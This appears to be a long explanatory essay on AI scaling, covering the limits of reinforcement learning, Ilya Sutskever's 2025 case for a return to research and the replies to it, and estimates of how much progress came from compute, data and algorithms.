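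Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that the cost per task can also rise because models are doing bigger tasks. Paying 30 times as much for an answer to the same question is a poor bargain, but it may be worthwhile if the answer replaces a week of someone's work. Redwood Research thinks most recent progress probably did not come from unsustainable increases in inference.

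Epoch AI is less convinced by Ord's comparison of RL and inference. He read the slopes from a few points on graphs that mostly lacked numbers, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget. Epoch AI notes that the final recipe in Khatri and colleagues' experiments had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though at much smaller scale than o1 or o3. So Ord's figure of a million is best read as an estimate for the methods of 2024 and early 2025. His point about the budget is stronger because it doesn't depend on the exact slope. Once RL takes up most of a company's compute, it can't keep growing much faster than the company's total compute.

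### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RL lets a model solve problems that its pretrained version could not. It used pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If RL adds abilities, the trained model should score higher than the pretrained one however large k becomes.

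Across several Qwen and Llama models, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on a single attempt, but the original models overtook the trained ones when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern was similar for problems with images and for coding, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

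Both results can hold if RL makes a model much more reliable but narrows the range of problems it can solve. In a hypothetical case with two problems, the original model solves the first 5% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 95% of the time and the second never. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 3% to 47.5%, but with 256 attempts it falls from about 96% to 50%.

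Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest correct answers and found that most of those problems had at least one sound solution. The original model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they checked this on only two problems. Six RL methods gave similar results, and making the trained model's answers more varied didn't close the gap. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's solutions did extend the range of problems it could solve.

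Their experiments used fairly small models and little RL by the standards of leading companies, and they left open whether more RL would change the result. In a longer training run called ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues used 16,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which reportedly found solution strategies beyond those of the original. Epoch AI also says that RL has enabled models to do tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference compute, including many of the software tasks used by the research group METR. The debate was still going in June 2026, when the title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicted the first group's result.

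The disagreement is partly about what counts as an ability. A language model gives some probability to every possible string of tokens, so with enough attempts it could write any solution by chance. But if a task has 100 steps that must all go right, and RL raises a model's success rate per step from 90% to 99%, its success rate on the whole task rises from about one in 38,000 to more than one in three. The model can now do the job, even if RL taught it no new kind of step. The evidence from short problems with small models favors the view that RL mostly draws out abilities the model gained in pretraining. Greater reliability can still amount to a new ability on long tasks, and tests on short problems don't show how far RL can improve performance there.

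### Beyond tasks with checkable answers

Ord suspects that RL will produce narrower gains because it yields so little information. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody selected, so a better score in one area used to indicate improvement in many others. RL has tended to produce specialized systems. DeepMind's early game-playing systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If the same holds for language models, developers will get large gains on the tasks they train for and fewer unexpected gains on other tasks.

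The early reasoning models fit this view reasonably well. R1-Zero was poor at writing, and o1-preview's advantage disappeared on some language tasks. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together and both improved predictably, but this shows only that RL can cover two subjects at once. In February 2026, Epoch AI wrote that much of the effort since o1 and o3 had gone into applying RL to domains beyond mathematics and coding. Developers would have less need to do this if training on mathematics carried over fully to other domains, but this evidence is indirect and compatible with a good deal of transfer.

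### Strict and broad scaling

None of these gains is evidence for scaling in the strict sense. Strict scaling still matters, though, because larger pretrained models reach a higher maximum performance with RL and solve hard problems that smaller models can't solve even with extra thinking time.

The clearest evidence that scaling in the broad sense brings gains is the 100,000 GPU-hour run by Khatri and colleagues. They kept the recipe fixed and increased the compute, and the score rose as forecast, though toward a ceiling. Letting an existing model reason for longer is also scaling in the broad sense. The step from GPT-4o to o1 was partly research, since OpenAI had to develop the training method before it could scale up the compute. The rise in the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 came entirely from research, which corrected small numerical mismatches between the program that wrote the attempts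 and the one that learned from them.

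## Sutskever's 2025 argument for a return to research, and the replies

In a November 25, 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever argued that AI was leaving an age of scaling and returning to an age of research. A year earlier he had said that pretraining had plateaued and that its data would run out. This time he gave a fuller argument, and Patel questioned most of its steps. The argument begins with pretraining, which is scaling in the strict sense, but its conclusion also covers scaling in the broad sense.

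### Two ages

Sutskever dates the first age of research from 2012 to 2020, give or take a few years. It began with AlexNet, an image-recognition network he helped create, and researchers spent those years trying many ideas. After the scaling laws and GPT-3 appeared, nearly everyone spent 2020 to 2025 putting more compute and data into larger networks.

Sutskever thinks companies liked pretraining because it was a low-risk way to spend money. A company that buys more chips and text for a known recipe can be fairly sure of getting a better model, while one that asks its researchers to come up with something new may get nothing. He thinks this led the field to stop looking elsewhere, until there were "more companies than ideas."

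Sutskever argued that the pretraining recipe can't go on forever because the data is finite, though he gave no date. He granted that Google's Gemini team seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. According to gdymind's notes from a conference the following month, a speaker from that team doubted that pretraining data was running out, since Gemini had used only a portion of the video data. Sutskever said that a company that runs short can change its pretraining recipe, turn to reinforcement learning (RL) or try something else. It then has to choose a method as well as how much to scale it.

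Sutskever was reluctant to describe the growth of RL as scaling. He said companies now used more compute for RL than for pretraining, though his only source was what people said on Twitter. He thought developers should ask whether they could use that compute more productively, since each attempt teaches the model so little.

Sutskever's boldest premise is that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. He offered no calculation to support it. The refitted Chinchilla formula predicts that 100 times the compute, with enough fresh text, would remove about 56% of the loss that remains above the floor, but it does not predict which abilities would follow. The increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was nearly as large, and many people thought it transformed what the models could do. Sutskever therefore needs a reason to expect less from the next increase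 of that size, and the one he gives is that models generalize badly.

### Good scores and a returning bug

Sutskever said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people," meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to situations unlike their training. He used this to explain why models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact lagged far behind.

His example was a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model fixes it but brings back the first, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. A person who can solve programming contest problems would hardly ever do that.

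One explanation Sutskever considered is that RL makes models too narrowly focused, but he described another in more detail. Pretraining used all the available data, whereas RL requires someone to choose the tasks. Companies have teams that build training environments, each a set of tasks with a way to score the attempts. Those teams want the next model to look good at launch, so they take inspiration from the benchmarks. A model trained this way can do well on a benchmark and similar tasks but still be poor at the work the benchmark was supposed to represent.

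Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours, works through every problem, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more.

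Patel suggested that pretraining might be the 10,000 hours of practice, already contained in the text. If so, a model could lack the second student's talent even before RL begins. He saw two possible remedies, which were to keep adding environments until the training covers good judgment as well as contest problems, or to find a way for training in one environment to improve performance in others. Adding environments is scaling in the broad sense, while finding that method would take research. Much of the dispute depends on whether adding enough environments would produce the same transfer.

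Sutskever's account of benchmark-inspired training is plausible, but he presented it as something he had heard and inferred, and he gave no measurements. Slow adoption could also explain the weak economic impact, even if models generalize well. In *AI #193*, the blogger thezvi quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who in late 2026 still occasionally met companies among the hundred largest in the United States that used no coding agents.

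Models' abilities were still uneven by then, however. In his review of GPT-6.2 Astra in *AI #197*, thezvi found the new model more intelligent but less useful in many ways. This is one user's impression, but it matches the pattern Sutskever described.

### What people do better

Evolution might explain why people learn some things so quickly. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so a child may be born with much of what those skills require. Sutskever accepted this for vision, hearing and movement. He recalled that at the age of five he could already recognize cars well enough for driving, though he had seen little beyond his parents' house.

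Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them, yet people learn them reliably and from little data. Sutskever concluded that people "might have just better machine learning, period," meaning a better general way of learning. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because mathematics may draw on older abilities, such as spatial reasoning and language, and students learn it from teachers and textbooks that earlier generations have spent centuries improving.

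Part of this better learning may be a good value function, which estimates partway through a task how well things are going. With one, a model can learn without waiting for the end of an attempt. Suppose a chess program puts its chance of winning at 60% before a move and 30% after the opponent's reply. It can mark the move down immediately, without playing out the game. The standard rule is

V(s) ← V(s) + η × [r + V(s′) − V(s)]

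where V(s) is the estimated value of the current situation, s′ is the next situation, r is any reward received on the way and η sets the size of the correction. Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described this kind of learning mathematically in the 1980s, and the brain's dopamine system turned out to use it too, as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts.

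Sutskever suspects that emotions help form the human value function. He recalled a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man remained articulate and did well on tests, but took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a skeptical commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions how much this case shows, because the damage may have left some emotion intact and may also have harmed the man's reasoning directly.

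Patel pointed out that DeepSeek had found it hard to judge a half-finished solution, since a model may follow a wrong idea and then turn back. Sutskever replied that this showed a lack of faith in deep learning. But he also said that a value function only makes RL faster, and that RL could achieve the same results without one. So the missing ingredient must be something deeper. He said he had many opinions about it but couldn't discuss them freely. He cited people as proof that better learning is possible, but added that neurons may do more computing than researchers assume.

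### How much compute a new idea needs

Sutskever argued that proving a new idea takes a lot of compute, but not the largest amount anyone has. AlexNet used two GPUs, the processors on which most AI models run. The experiments that introduced the transformer in 2017 used between 8 and 64, which he thought might equal two of today's. He added that the first reasoning models weren't the most compute-heavy projects of their time either. He agreed, though, that much more compute helps in building the best possible system.

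Patel replied that the transformer didn't become famous immediately, and that people adopted it because it kept working at larger scales. Sutskever agreed. This is a difficulty for a company with fifty ideas and limited compute. Small tests would have underrated written reasoning steps, which helped only large models, and overrated some RL methods that led with little compute but later fell behind. Lists of famous experiments also leave out the compute used on ideas that failed.

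The claim matters commercially to Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), because investors have more reason to back SSI if ideas are scarcer than chips. At the time of the interview SSI had raised $3 billion, while Patel cited estimates that OpenAI alone spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments. Sutskever answered that his rivals have to use much of their compute to serve customers and that they divide the rest among many projects. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* guesses that SSI has no outstanding ideas that its rivals lack and that its secrecy conveniently hides this, but outsiders cannot check. Google and Anthropic have the opposite interest, since they have already spent heavily on scale.

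By 2026 SSI was also seeking more compute. In July, Nvidia announced an investment that should give the company about ten times as much training capacity, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, puts Nvidia's investment at $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $8 billion, citing *The Economist*. Sutskever said he now had research that deserved to be scaled, which is consistent with his view in the interview that the idea comes first and the large computer second. He and the advocates of scaling therefore disagree less about the value of compute than about what to use it for. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) raised the prospect of a first model, which would allow outsiders to evaluate SSI's work.

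### The forecast and the clarification

Patel asked when a system would learn as well as a person and then become superhuman. Sutskever said "5 to 20" years. He imagined something like an extremely gifted 15-year-old who knows little at first and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job. In the meantime, he expected the existing approach to "go some distance and then peter out." He thought companies could still earn enormous revenue from it, but perhaps not profits, because their models would be so alike.

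Many people took Sutskever to mean that scaling was finished. Within days he posted a clarification on X, which The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025) summarizes. He said that scaling the current technology would keep bringing improvements and progress would not stall, but "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder describes this as walking back his comments. The clarification conflicts with his use of "peter out" in the interview, but he had also said there that the current approach would continue to improve without becoming the system he had in mind.

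The clarification makes Sutskever's position easier to defend but harder to test, because higher benchmark scores can no longer refute it. Evidence against it would have to concern how models learn. If a model built with today's methods could learn an unfamiliar job from about as much experience as a new employee needs, his claim that something important is missing would be wrong.

### How much less data people need

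Sample efficiency is the measurable part of the generalization claim. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) compares how much language humans and models learn from. Someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, for roughly 15 hours a day, takes in about 200 million tokens by age 18. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times the human figure and 100 trillion is 500,000 times, so Patel's description of the gap as close to a millionfold is at the high end.

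The ratio compares how much each learner took in, not how much each needed to reach the same level. A frontier model learns something about thousands of subjects, far more than any person does. Sutskever conceded that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model, but said the 15-year-old knows it more deeply. But GPT-3 had already been trained on 1,500 times as much text as the adult in Patel's comparison had read, and it reasoned far worse, so the difference in breadth is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

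A common objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, so a fair comparison with human learning should include billions of years of it. Patel answers that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's parameters take up terabytes, so the genome can't contain anything like a pretrained network. The genome is actually under 1 gigabyte, at two bits for each of its three billion letters. He thinks evolution more likely supplied good settings and objectives for learning, and that the learning itself happens within a lifetime. This answer still gives evolution a large role, but it helps Sutskever's case, because if evolution contributed a better way to learn, AI developers are missing a method that more text won't supply.

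People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting this sensory data would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, reducing the gap with a model trained on 100 trillion tokens to between about 1,000 and 10,000 times. He argues that the extra data can't be what makes people smart, because people who are blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else. This shows that neither sight nor hearing is essential on its own, but sensory experience may still contribute, since a blind person still hears and touches, and a deaf person still sees and touches.

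Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, and the brain has perhaps 100 trillion connections, against Patel's rough figure of 5 trillion parameters for a frontier model. Could a brain-sized model learn as efficiently as a person? The Chinchilla formula puts a limit on this. At the compute-optimal point, the part of the loss due to limited size is β/α times the part due to limited data. With unlimited parameters the size part disappears, and the data part can grow to fill its place without raising the loss. The model can then manage with less text by a factor of

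(1 + β/α)^(1/β).

This is about 8.5 with DeepMind's constants and 7 with the refitted ones, close to the factor of ten that Patel gives. Kim and colleagues got a factor of about five by combining unlimited model size, strong weight decay and ensembles. Gains of this size are small compared with a gap of thousands or more. Both results assume roughly current training methods, so they support Patel's conclusion that people are on a different scaling curve.

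Patel's driving example is weaker. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel says that even with 16 years of life added, the teenager has used at least 1,000 to 10,000 times less data than Waymo and Tesla needed. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer. At 25 miles an hour, that is 8 million hours, only about 90 times as long as a 16-year-old has been awake. Reaching Patel's figure requires counting billions of miles of simulated driving, or the experience of Tesla's much larger fleet.

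Patel's best evidence is how much expert help models need to learn new skills after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, but companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring guides for each skill they want to add to a model. Comparing pretraining to evolution doesn't explain this difference, because the model has already been pretrained. Models can also learn from a few examples in a prompt, as GPT-3 did, which is a partial counterexample, but they don't retain what they learned once the prompt is gone.

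These arguments leave open whether sample efficiency matters commercially. A model has to learn from every public program on the internet only once and can then use the skill in billions of conversations, whereas a person who needed to read that much before writing a program would never be worth training. Patel therefore thinks developers can train models very inefficiently and still make money on common tasks. The weakness would show in jobs that regularly involve problems very different from anything in the training data, and he counts software engineering among them.

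### Those who see no wall

Google released Gemini 3 a week before the interview. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, attributed its gains to better pretraining and post-training. In a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces, he rejected the popular belief that scaling was over, said the jump from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, and concluded, "No walls in sight!" He called post-training a "total greenfield" with plenty of room for better algorithms.

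This is good evidence against the view that pretraining had stopped bringing gains. It is weaker evidence for scaling in the strict sense, because Vinyals wrote of improving pretraining and didn't say how much came from more parameters, more data or a better recipe. If Gemini 3 was a much larger model, as Kellogg inferred, then scale contributed, but a new recipe could have too. Sutskever had allowed for this case when he mentioned Gemini and listed a different pretraining recipe among the options for companies short of data. He and Vinyals differ in how much they expect from further improvements of this kind.

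Dario Amodei disagrees with Sutskever more directly. In a conversation with Patel in February 2026, he said he still held a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever techniques matter little next to compute, the amount and breadth of data, training time and an objective that scales. His claim is about scaling in the broad sense, since he counted RL as another objective that scales and said its gains were following the same pattern as those of pretraining.

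Amodei also answered the analogy of the two students by pointing to early language models, which generalized poorly when trained on narrow collections of text and began to generalize when developers trained them on a wide sweep of the internet. He expects the same of RL as the range of tasks widens. He accepts that models need far more data than people, but he thinks of pretraining as something between evolution and a human lifetime, and thinks learning from a long prompt makes up for much of what a person learns on the job. If he is right, models could gain the missing ability without a new principle. The genome argument counts against part of his comparison with evolution, but his prediction about training RL on more kinds of tasks is separate and can be tested.

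Mathematical results from 2026 favor him. thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about the distribution of prime numbers, and that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Drilling on old problems doesn't supply the answer to an unsolved one, so this result fits poorly with the picture of a student who has merely memorized the techniques. But proofs are ideal for current methods, because a checker can score every attempt. The result doesn't show how well a model learns without such a checker, or how much data it needs.

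Another reply is that if models can do a large part of AI research, developers could use scaled-up versions of today's systems to look for whatever Sutskever thinks is missing. According to *AI #193*, Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI, though this is a company's warning about the near future, not a measurement. Sutskever doubts that simply multiplying researchers would help much. He said even copies of himself would bring diminishing returns, because research needs people who think differently from one another, and models pretrained on the same data are too similar.

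### Those who go further

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the problem is the design of language models. "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs," Transformer quotes him as saying. He wants to replace models that predict raw data, whether words or pixels, with a design called JEPA, which compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary. This lets it ignore details that are irrelevant or impossible to predict. A second system would use JEPA to simulate possible actions, choose one, and learn from the results. His company, AMI Labs, is developing models of this kind. A robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 has followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.

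Sutskever doesn't rule out pretraining as part of the answer, and he is confident that deep learning can learn almost anything. LeCun, who also works with deep learning, objects to what language models learn to predict. The mathematical results are stronger evidence against LeCun's view than Sutskever's, at least if LeCun's claim covers abstract reasoning, because a system built on next-token prediction evidently completed long chains of it. They have little bearing on LeCun's claim about the physical world, where models still need far more experience than people do. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and notes that language models might reach human-level ability before any alternative is ready.

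Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* is the classic argument for methods that use more computation, but he doesn't consider language models a good example of one. In a conversation with Patel in September 2025, he said that they learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and that they have no goal and no way to learn from experience that they were wrong. He would start with an agent that acts and learns continually, whereas Sutskever would start with a capable learner, which may come partly from pretraining, and then have it learn on the job. Progress through RL fits Sutton's emphasis on trial and error, but the models that made this progress were first trained on a large amount of human text, and developers still freeze their parameters after training. The gains of 2026 therefore show that human text is a more productive starting point than he had suggested,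 but not whether it is the best one.

In 2022, three years before Sutskever's argument, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. The essay argued that scaling would not give neural networks reliable reasoning and that they should be combined with systems that manipulate explicit symbols and rules. The title was wrong if read as a forecast that progress would soon halt, since GPT-4 appeared a year later and large gains followed. His proposed remedy has held up better. A language model that writes proofs for Lean to check combines a neural network with a symbolic program, which Marcus can claim as partial support. However, the network still finds the proof, and it got better at doing so through the kind of training he had doubted. Unlike Marcus, Sutskever expects neural networks to learn what they need without built-in rules.

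Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, questions whether scale was ever as dependable as Sutskever says it was between 2020 and 2025. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between compute and performance is uncertain and changing, and that small models now often beat much larger older ones. But developers now overtrain their small models, so many of these comparisons are better evidence about size than about compute. Benchmark gains in 2026 don't refute her, because she expects progress to continue through better data, better training and models that adapt after release. Judging her claim requires knowing how much models would have improved if compute had stayed the same.

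## How much progress came from compute, data and algorithms

Researchers have to estimate how much language models would have improved without more compute by working backward from the models that developers trained, since nobody can rerun the past decade with computing budgets frozen. The answer matters for Sutskever's distinction between an age of research and an age of scaling. If better methods and data supplied much of the gain between 2020 and 2025, companies were doing research throughout the age of scaling.

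### Effective compute

Researchers usually measure gains in efficiency by comparing the training compute needed to reach the same performance in different years. If a score that took 3 × 10²³ FLOP in one year takes 10²³ the next, training has become three times as efficient. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although it includes gains from better training text. Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some base year. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute of the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year and efficiency two- to sixfold, so effective compute has grown 10- to 30-fold a year.

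The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, who collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and an older collection of news text. They took DeepMind's loss formula and let each parameter and each token count for more as the years passed:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

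Y is the year, Y₀ is the base year, and the fit determines α′ and β′. Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add. If effective parameters doubled every 12 months and effective data every 24 months, effective compute would double every 8 months. The fitted doubling time was 8.4 months, which means growth of a little under threefold a year.

The 2024 paper applies this to the period from 2014 to 2023. Efficiency rose about 22,000-fold and actual compute about a million-fold, so effective compute rose about 22 billion-fold. If we divide the credit by counting factors of ten, compute accounts for 6 of the 10.3, or 58%, and efficiency gains account for the rest.

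The 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, since nobody in 2014 trained a model with enough compute to test it. Ho and colleagues also estimated each factor's share of the improvement by calculating how much it lowered the predicted perplexity, averaged over the possible combinations of the other factors. By this method, larger models and more text account for 60% to 95% of the improvement, including 81% between a 2012 network and GPT-3 and 93% between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3.

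### From 3 times a year to 60

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured abilities instead of loss. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one score per model, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For models trained with the same recipe, they assume that

score = k × ln(compute) + b,

where b measures the quality of the recipe. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give 20.

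This fit comes closest to showing what would have happened with constant compute. Better recipes alone would have raised the leading score by about 0.3 a year, slightly more than half of the actual rise of 0.55. But the uncertainty range is 0.1 to 0.5 a year, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the actual rise.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives much higher figures. Scher studied catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls once some model has reached it. For each level of an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, then drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average.

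| Estimate | Based on | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss, 2012–2023 | 3 times | 1.8 to 6.3 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined benchmark score | 6 times | 1 to 50 times |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catch-up on benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 times, around Scher's own forecast of 20 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different kinds of improvement. The 2024 figure covers only pretraining. Benchmark scores also reflect gains from later training, such as the early reasoning methods that Epoch AI estimated were equivalent to about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. None of these measures includes the extra inference compute that reasoning models use. Scher gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which outscored Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months later with a tenth of the training compute.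 That is about a 40-fold gain in training efficiency per year, but the newer model wrote so many more tokens per answer that it cost more to run.

Catching up is also easier than advancing the frontier. A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, and the larger model's compute is usually left out of the accounting. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Such methods don't show how to build a better model than the larger one with the same budget.

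Unusual models can also distort Scher's results. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in his data to reach one capability level, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with an estimated tenth of the compute, though models in general had not become ten times more efficient in that week. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Rohin Shah, a coauthor of the "Rosetta Stone" paper, objected that the result depended on a few inefficient models. Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which left the median at 16 and lowered the weighted average to 44. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because newer models are more likely to have been tuned for benchmarks. He agreed that threefold a year was too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

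The lower estimates also have problems. The 2024 paper assumes that all developers had equally good recipes at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate. Epoch AI later widened the paper's range to between 1.5 and 64 times a year. Epoch AI's own best guess, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against treating similar halving times in separate studies as confirmation, since some describe the cost of training and others the cost of use.

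### Who gains from better methods

The difference between catching up and leading also appears in a larger set of models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to its training compute, release period and developer. At the frontier, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. Frontier compute grew about 5,000-fold in the data, while improvements shared across the field were equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

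Below the frontier, methods mattered far more. The compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold. Even within a single company, some models used compute about 40 times as efficiently as others.

This is good evidence that developers needed scale to lead, at least on that benchmark. But Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as 6ND, which leaves out reinforcement learning, and their data ends soon after GPT-4.5. They also looked for efficiency gains that are the same at every scale. If a new method helps more as compute grows, their estimate of compute's effect can include part of the method's benefit.

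### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They took a small modern transformer, replaced individual components with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Better normalization, optimizers, activation functions and ways of encoding word order mostly brought less than a twofold gain each.

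All the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to transformers, produced a combined gain of 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for mixtures of experts, tokenizers and better data brought the total to about 76, which left a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared designs at different amounts of compute. At a high loss, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, but at a lower loss it needed 29 times as much. The gap grows because the two designs have different scaling exponents. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) for LSTMs and C^(−b) for transformers, with b larger than a. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs more compute by a factor proportional to

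C^(b/a − 1).

With illustrative exponents of 0.07 and 0.09, each tenfold increase in compute nearly doubles the transformer's advantage, even if nobody improves the transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, moving from LSTMs to transformers sized by the 2020 rule increased compute efficiency 352-fold, and the 2022 correction to model size and data increased it another 3.7-fold. The remaining improvements contributed a further 2.6-fold gain, for a total of about 3,360-fold. The first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale, make up 88% of the total when measured logarithmically. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

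The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the baseline. In one example, developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with growing budgets. Its efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, but its advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, which implies no progress. Because the developers adopt no new methods, the 63% trend is no basis for predicting future ones.

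The study's main weakness is its extrapolation. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale of the conclusion. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have a steeper curve. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the two scale-dependent changes still supplied most of the explained gain when they altered the difference between the exponents by 25%. The direction of the effect is also plausible given Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which puts the transformer's advantage at 10 to 50 times at large scale.

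If the finding holds, there is no unique way to divide the credit between compute and algorithms. The transformer would have been a modest improvement without the extra compute, which would have led to much less progress without the transformer. Effective compute is still a useful summary, but its two factors are not independent, because the efficiency gain grows with compute.

### Better data or better models

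*Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues for treating data as a third term alongside compute and algorithms, rather than including it in "algorithmic progress". Developers replaced loosely filtered web pages with carefully selected text, often adding text written by models. A comparison of losses can easily miss this improvement, because a model trained on better text does not necessarily have a lower loss on a different dataset.

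In September 2026, Patel and Han reported an experiment that separated the effects of data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest text collection was OpenWebText, a small set of pages linked from Reddit, and the latest was the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They trained different combinations of recipe and text from scratch with 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the same tokenizer for every model. At each compute budget they looked for the best model size, and they then scored the models on ten benchmarks.

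At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 was worth 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in model recipes 3.7 times. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the sum of the two gains. A good data set helped old and new recipes by similar amounts, and adding one effect for the data set and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. Measured together, however, the two improvements were worth about 15 times as much compute over the six years, or 1.57 times a year, compared with the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains would give.

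The experiment's small scale probably makes data look more important than it would at larger scales. Its largest runs used less than a millionth of GPT-4's estimated compute. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so filtering helps it a lot, whereas a large model may do better with more text, even if its average quality is lower. The experiment also couldn't show the value of many model improvements. Some stop very large training runs from becoming unstable, and others save memory or make long passages practical. Patel and Han themselves think the main contribution of model research was to make larger amounts of compute usable.

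The results also depend on the benchmarks, which were ten fairly easy tests made up mostly of multiple-choice questions in English. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes code, patents and medical papers, did worse on these tests than models trained on the older OpenWebText, but might have done better on coding or technical questions. The experiment also didn't test synthetic data or reinforcement learning. It is good evidence that better text mattered for small models, but the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 doesn't apply to frontier systems.

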